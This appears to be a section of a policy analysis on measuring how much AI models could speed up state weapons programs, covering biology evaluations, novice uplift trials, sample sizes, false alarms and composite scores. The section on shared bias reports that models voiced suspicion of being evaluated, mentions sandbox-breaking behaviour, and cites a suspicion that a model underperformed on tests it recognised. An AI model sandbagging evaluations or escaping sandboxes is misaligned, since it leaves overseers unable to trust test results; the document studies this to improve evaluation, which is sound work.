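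Some evidence suggests that outside help makes a difference on average. *Spreading Temptation* analysed more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Governments that already wanted a bomb may have sought such assistance, so the agreements may not have caused all of the difference. But the finding fits poorly with the idea that management is the only bottleneck. It also suggests that technical help can increase the number of programs, an effect that none of the three versions above includes.

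Success rates alone can't show how difficulty is spread across the steps of a project, or how much help with one step would raise the overall chance of success. Three successes in ten attempts could mean four independent steps with a 74% chance each, because 0.74⁴ is about 0.30. They could also mean one difficult step with a 30% chance and other steps that always succeed. Suppose a model raises the chance of one step by 16 points. In the first case, the overall chance rises from 30% to about 36%, whichever step the model helps with. In the second, it rises to 46% if the model helps with the difficult step, and help with any other step makes no difference.

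The record also leaves out programs that nobody discovered. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that there have probably been few of these, partly because a weapon deters more if others know about it and partly because new leaders sometimes reveal old programs. Both reasons apply better to successful programs than to small ones that a government abandoned early, so the failures that historians can study may not be typical.

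Detailed records of individual programs would be more useful than success rates. To identify a bottleneck, an analyst would need to know how long each stage took, which stages waited for others, and what happened when the program received more money or staff. Some of this information is available for Iraq and Libya because inspectors entered their facilities after the programs had ended. Those programs were nuclear, so an analyst may learn little from them about bottlenecks in chemical or biological work.

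## What developers can measure, and what errors do to each rule

Governments keep most records of their weapons programs secret, so AI developers depend mainly on tests of their own models. The published tests are mostly about biology. They show fairly well whether a model can supply a specialist's knowledge, but they are a poor guide to how many months or dollars it would save a government.

### What the current biology tests cover

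Judging by their titles, four of the eight biological tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-Rosalind-6 cover knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, and the other four cover predicting how proteins, viruses and other biological systems behave. These tests relate mainly to expertise and, more loosely, to novelty of design. According to Infobae, OpenAI cautioned that they measure specific abilities and do not fully examine the model's capacity to cause biological harm.

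Some of the most relevant results for state programs come from tests that OpenAI ran to show the benefits of GPT-Rosalind-6. The model scored 61.3% on tasks supplied by working scientists, up from 44.0% for its predecessor. The single-attempt success rate on genomic data analysis rose from 16.7% to 37.7%. State programs also employ working scientists, and much of their work is presumably ordinary research like this. But OpenAI tested the model alone, so the scores don't show how much sooner a scientist would finish with its help.

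Turner cites several newer tests from the November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory task covers several weeks of work in a well-resourced, advanced facility, which is closer to a state program's conditions than most tests are. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would be concerning. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that each of 21 experiments, with unpublished results from seven academics, supports a given hypothesis. A model that did this well could help a program avoid some failed experiments, but 21 results are too few to detect a small improvement.

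OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to get ideas for new threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They found the model weak at combining known concepts into anything new. The two scientists used short, open-ended prompts to simulate an adversary without specialised knowledge, so even this exercise did not represent how an expert team would use the model.

Anthropic relies more on people working with its models. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous abilities, and two uplift trials. *Section 2*, an online summary of that card, gives results for the trial on virology protocols. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5, and nobody produced a complete protocol. They did best with the newest model, but did worse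 with Opus 4.6 than with the model it replaced. That difference of one failure could be a real regression or chance.

### Two large trials with novices

The best evidence on practical laboratory work is a randomised trial, *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology*, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. It compared 153 novices, some of whom could use AI models while the rest had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. Those percentages fit 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one person's result changes either figure by more than a percentage point.

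Hong and colleagues estimated that novices were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical individual task when they had a model (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with a model making novices anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold effect on such tasks, but weak evidence about a moderate one. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to detect even a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%.

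Amazon's July 2026 study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues), covers all four kinds of weapon but only planning on paper. In the study, 527 novices wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. One group had only ordinary internet search, a second used a pre-release model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model on a second day. A pool of 67 specialists graded the plans without knowing whether a model had helped.

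The graders rated the model's instruction at expert level or better in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological, 26% of nuclear and 19% of biological ones, all above the study's 10% cutoff. But the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the cutoffs when the tests were repeated.

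A model can explain something as well as a PhD-level teacher while the people it helps write no better plans than people using a search engine. A model's high score on a knowledge test is therefore weak evidence of uplift, at least for novices.

Developers can learn little about state teams from either trial. Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded people with medium or high skill, and the attacker in their scenarios had only $7,500, or $75,000 in the nuclear case. The ratios don't transfer to state teams either. If experienced staff already succeed at a task 80% of the time, multiplying that by 1.4 gives an impossible success rate of 112%.

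Experts also fail for different reasons. A novice may ruin an experiment through poor technique, whereas an experienced team mostly fails at problems that are hard for everyone, and a model may not help with those. But experts can recognise and ignore a bad suggestion, so they might get more from the same model than a novice who follows every instruction. A state team could therefore gain more or less than the novice result suggests.

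### The nearest tests for each dimension

Anthropic has come closest to testing time saved. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes specialists using the model on two research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the specialists' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without it. If they used all 16 hours, or two working days, the model saved them about 13 working days.

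However, the quoted passages mention no control group, so the 15 days appear to be an estimate of what would have happened without the model, not a measurement. No submission has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so some of the time saved was on work no program could use. A team without the model might also have skipped most of that work and reached an equally good plan in five days.

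Developers measure acceleration more carefully in AI research, where they can observe their own staff. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling in the pace of progress. thezvi cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. The estimate is for an internal model that thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. Anthropic has since declared the threshold met, based on what it expects from future models. Even with data from inside the company, the estimate alone was not enough to establish whether the pace had doubled, and no developer has comparable data from a weapons laboratory.

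The tests for the remaining dimensions are more indirect. Amazon's study fixed the attacker's budget, so it could not show whether a model saves money. It roughly measured concealment by asking specialists in security and terrorism to estimate the chance that the authorities would stop the attacker at each stage. But hiding one person who has a few thousand dollars is a different problem from hiding a government site from inspectors and satellites.

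| Dimension | What to measure | Nearest published test | Who could run it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | months an experienced team needs, with and without the model | graders' estimates of working days saved with Mythos 5.2 | developer or outside evaluator, on harmless tasks | a control group; which stages delay the whole program |
| Cost | spending needed for the same result | Bio-Probe, indirectly, if better predictions prevent failed experiments | developer with partner laboratories | a trial in which teams control their own budgets |
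| Scale | output per year, or lines of work per specialist | Sequitur's simulated laboratory, indirectly | outside evaluator with an automated laboratory | real output, and how much a program could use |
| Concealment | chance of detection before a given date | experts' estimates in the study by Gupta and colleagues | government with classified access | real detection methods and state-sized facilities |
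| Expertise | whether a team succeeds without its specialist | Anthropic's expert red-teaming | developer with outside specialists | more experts; similar teams without the model |
| Novelty of design | workable new designs | OpenAI's exercise with two pandemic experts | developer and government together | a safe way to check that a design would work |

Companies and governments may well have better unpublished tests. On the published evidence, a developer could fill in the expertise row with some confidence and the time row with a rough estimate. It would mostly be guessing about cost, scale and concealment, which are three of the five gains in the invented program.

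### How Anthropic reached its verdict on Mythos 5.1

Expertise is the best-tested dimension, so CB-2, which covers whether a model can replace rare specialists, should be the easiest threshold to check. In September 2026 Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 against it with exercises run by people and two automated tasks in computational biology. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the system card, and METR's external testing covered AI research, not weapons.

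Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied heavily on subjective assessments by a few specialists, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no sign that a third party had assessed the model's chemical and biological abilities or checked Anthropic's reasoning about them.

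The reviewers also suspected that the score on one automated task understated the model's ability. People could spend two to three hours on the task, while Anthropic limited the model to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If a larger budget would have raised the model's score, the published result understates what a government could get by paying for more computation.

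Using so few experts makes it easy to miss a rare success. Suppose a model can provide an insight worthy of a world-class specialist, but only one expert team in five gets it. Three teams would all miss it about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). With ten teams, the chance of missing it falls to 11%, and with 14 it falls below 5%. A state program could keep trying for months, so the success rate in a short exercise matters less to it than whether success is possible.

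Third-party testing in biology is feasible. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes independent tests of an OpenAI model before its release. In one test, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. That test measures safeguards, but a developer also needs to know what the model can do for an expert once the safeguards fail. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Frontier Design and METR as outside testers of Mythos 5.2, but the passage is about unsafe behaviour by the model, not weapons.

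### Why small gains are the hardest to detect

A trial needs many more participants to detect a small effect than a large one. The table shows how many participants each group needs if the success rate without the model is 50%. It assumes a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Success rate with the model | Participants, or teams, in each group |
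|---|---|
| 90% | 20 |
| 80% | 39 |
| 70% | 93 |
| 60% | 388 |
| 55% | 1,565 |

Halving the effect to be detected roughly quadruples the number of participants required. If the program works in teams, each team counts as one participant, so showing a rise from 50% to 60% would take 776 experienced teams. No country has that many bioweapons teams, and a developer would struggle to recruit even 40 teams of comparable scientists. An early RAND trial on biological attack planning had only 15 teams, as Gupta and colleagues note, and found no significant difference.

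Yet gains of this size can double a program's overall chance of success if they occur at each of four stages. A developer that ran a separate trial for each stage, with 50 teams per group, would probably find no significant effect in any trial. It might report "no evidence of uplift" for a model that doubled the program's chances. A trial of all four stages together would need about 300 teams per group to detect the effect, fewer than a single-stage trial would need, but each team would have to complete the whole sequence.

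Developers can get more from a small sample by timing the work instead of recording only success or failure. Suppose teams' times vary by about 30% around the average, and the model cuts the average by 10%. A trial with separate groups would need about 140 teams in each. If every team instead does two comparable tasks, one with the model and one without, differences between teams largely cancel out. If the difference between a team's two times has a spread of 15%, about 20 teams would be enough.

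The order of the tasks has to be random, or practice will look like uplift. Amazon's study has this weakness in its comparison of original and revised plans. Everyone who revised a plan on the second day had the model, so some of the improvement could have come from an extra day's thought. Requiring an effect in plans written from scratch as well was a sensible precaution.

A developer that can't run a large trial should at least report the range of effects consistent with its data. "Between 5% slower and 25% faster" is much more useful than "no significant difference", because readers can see whether the range includes a gain that would matter.

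### False alarms under an any-one rule

Even a developer that could test every dimension would make errors, and these affect each rule differently. If a developer using an any-one rule runs five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%.

A company that released six harmless models a year under this rule would have a 79% chance of wrongly restricting at least one, assuming errors in different releases are independent. The chance of wrongly restricting any given model is lower if the same flaw causes errors in several tests, and it falls to 5% if the five tests always err together.

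The usual remedy is to make each test stricter. Gupta and colleagues counted a large enough improvement on any one of their measures as material uplift, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the comparisons. Five tests at 1% each give a total false-alarm rate of 4.9%. But detecting a rise from 50% to 60% requires 577 participants per group at the 1% level, compared with 388 at 5%, so the correction makes small gains even harder to detect.

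Their requirement that an effect appear in both new and revised plans also reduces false alarms but increases misses. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and their errors are independent, both will detect it only 64% of the time. Chemical plans, for example, showed some operational improvement when participants revised them, but too little to count as material uplift. For a state program, where a miss could do far more harm than a false alarm, a developer might reasonably accept the 23% chance of a false alarm.

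A threshold on scarce expertise relies on one test, so false alarms don't accumulate across several. If that test has a 5% false-alarm rate, so does the threshold. But if that test misses a dangerous model, no other test can catch it. A developer that tested five dimensions would have a fair chance of noticing the model by its effect on time or cost, even if a panel of three specialists had underrated it.

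### Averages and shared bias

Composite scores handle random error best. If each of five ratings is independently off by about one point, their equally weighted mean is off by only about 0.45. Averaging over more dimensions reduces the error further.

Averaging does not correct a bias that all the ratings share. Suppose a model deserves a 3 on every dimension, but it performs below its ability whenever evaluators test it, and each rating comes out at 2.4. The mean is also 2.4, which is below the cut-off of 2.5. Five more tests with the same flaw would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

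Such a bias is a realistic worry. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes conflicting results for OpenAI's model. In OpenAI's own biological tests, scores fell slightly at the High level and rose slightly at the Critical level. Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and scored below its ability on them, deliberately or not.

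That would explain the pattern, but a simpler possible explanation is that these groups tested different abilities, some of which had improved more than others. The disagreement between the results may be more informative than their average. If the model did hold back in OpenAI's tests, averaging all the results would hide the problem, because the low scores would offset the one result that revealed it.

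More ordinary choices can also shift scores. Infobae reports that SecureBio's result for GPT-6 Astra on a biology test fell from 61.6% to 59.2% after a correction, because Astra had used web search and the comparison models had not. How refusals are scored matters even more, since GPT-Rosalind-6 passed OpenAI's mark for biological-risk knowledge only because refusals counted as correct answers.

OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower limit on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. If most shared errors make models look weaker than they are, the developer can partly correct for them by adding a margin to the composite score or lowering the cut-off. It would still have to guess the size of the margin, and errors can also have the opposite effect, as the web-search error did when it made Astra look stronger.

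### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Outcome thresholds suffer most from uncertainty because they multiply several estimates. Suppose a developer estimates five factors, such as the number of programs and the chance that each succeeds, and the true value of each could be up to three times higher or lower. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the uncertainty in the product is a factor of

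3^√5 ≈ 12.

An estimate of 1,000 additional deaths would then mean anything from about 90 to about 12,000. If all five errors went in the same direction, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. This could easily happen if one cautious or optimistic analyst made all five estimates.

A limit on the ratio of harm does much better because it depends on fewer uncertain estimates. The first version of the invented program had a ratio of 1.49, the product of three smaller gains. If each gain is uncertain by 10%, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.26 to 1.76. That range still includes the limit of 1.5, so the developer can't confidently clear the model, but better trials could improve the estimate.

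### Matching the rule to the data

The any-one rule needs a sound measurement for each dimension but no information about how the dimensions interact, so it suits a developer with a few large, well-designed trials. A composite score makes better use of many noisy measurements, provided they don't share a common bias. The ratio form of the outcome rule needs the most information, because the developer must also know what limits the program. When that information is available, the ratio form gives the most useful answer.

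A threshold on expertise is the easiest to apply with existing tests. This is a practical argument for CB-2, separate from Anthropic's claim that expertise is the main barrier. The argument is slightly uncomfortable, because a developer that measures only what it can already test may end up treating the best-tested dimension as the most important.

When the evidence is patchy or contradictory, as it is for GPT-6.2 Astra, only overall judgement can take into account why two results disagree. A panel can discount a result if the model seems to have recognised the test, whereas a formula would use the score as it stands. But a panel can also reconcile its verdict with almost any result. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have changed the verdict. A developer with patchy or contradictory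 evidence could use OpenAI's "cannot rule out" practice, as long as it publishes in advance how much doubt it will accept.

### What governments could supply

Governments have some of the data that developers lack. OpenAI writes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and laws restrict access to information and equipment. For now it concentrates on biological threats, and it plans to work with national security officials on assessing nuclear and radiological ones. A company can test whether a model knows published nuclear physics, but it can't easily tell whether an answer would help with a problem that remains secret.

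Testing for concealment raises much the same problem in any kind of program. A realistic test requires knowing how intelligence agencies find hidden sites, which the agencies will not tell an AI company. Officials with that knowledge could run the test themselves and report only whether the model cut the chance of detection by less than 5 percentage points, by 5 to 15, or by more. That would be enough for an any-one rule or a composite score, and would reveal little about the agencies' methods.

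AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are obvious candidates to organise such tests, with help from weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies. They should not have much trouble getting access to the models. Infobae reports that OpenAI already offers GPT-Rosalind-6 to government bodies through a separate route for approved work in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

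Classified testing would not solve the sample size problem. Governments have few people with weapons program experience, perhaps too few for even 20 paired trials, and some of them worked decades ago with very different tools. Outsiders also could not check a classified verdict, and a government may have its own reasons to want a model released or restricted. A second government could repeat the test only if the first shared the task.

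Governments may help most by supplying information about the weapons programs rather than about the model. The verdict on the invented program depended on which of its three versions was the real one, and no test of the model could settle that. An intelligence agency could tell the developer which version most resembles the programs it worries about, without naming a country or describing a facility.
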